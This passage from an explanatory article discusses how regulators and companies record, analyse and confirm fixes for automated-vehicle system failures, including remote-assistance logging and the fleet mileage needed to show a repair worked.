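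California also collects reports of system failures through the DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*. It records the time and location of each failure, which would help the state spot several cars failing at the same place. The causes are recorded in much less detail, and the code "software issue" could cover both a computer freezing and a system losing track of a pedestrian. A company might not report a case like Cruise's if it decided that the system had worked as designed.

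Companies should keep a record of each remote assistance request, including the image the worker saw, the worker's answer and what the car did next. Without that record, the January 2026 school-bus violation in Austin would look like a software error, even though a person had given the car a wrong answer. A British paper for the UN group distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. It also suggests possible requirements for how an ADS should behave when the support it expects doesn't arrive, which would be relevant during power cuts.

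Japan told the UN group that investigators may also struggle to reproduce a failure in an end-to-end system. After consulting governments and industry, Japan reported a common view that Regulation 185 generally works for these systems and that they should not be a special case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That view is fair when judging how a car drives, but a company that can't explain a failure can't be confident that a repair has removed the cause.

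Draft UN guidance expects manufacturers to analyse every reported occurrence but accepts that some analyses won't lead to a correction (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This is sensible, since other drivers cause many crashes. When a company does correct a fault, it should test both the old and new software on the scene that exposed the fault and on variations of that scene, then repeat those tests for every later release.

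Road data can then show whether the repair worked, if the fault was common enough. If a fault appeared once in 1.2 million miles before the repair, a fleet would have to drive about 36 million miles without a recurrence to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen by at least 90%. At 4 million miles a week, that takes nine weeks. The miles count only if the cars keep meeting the situation that caused the fault. For example, miles driven during the summer holidays can't show that a school-bus fault has been fixed.
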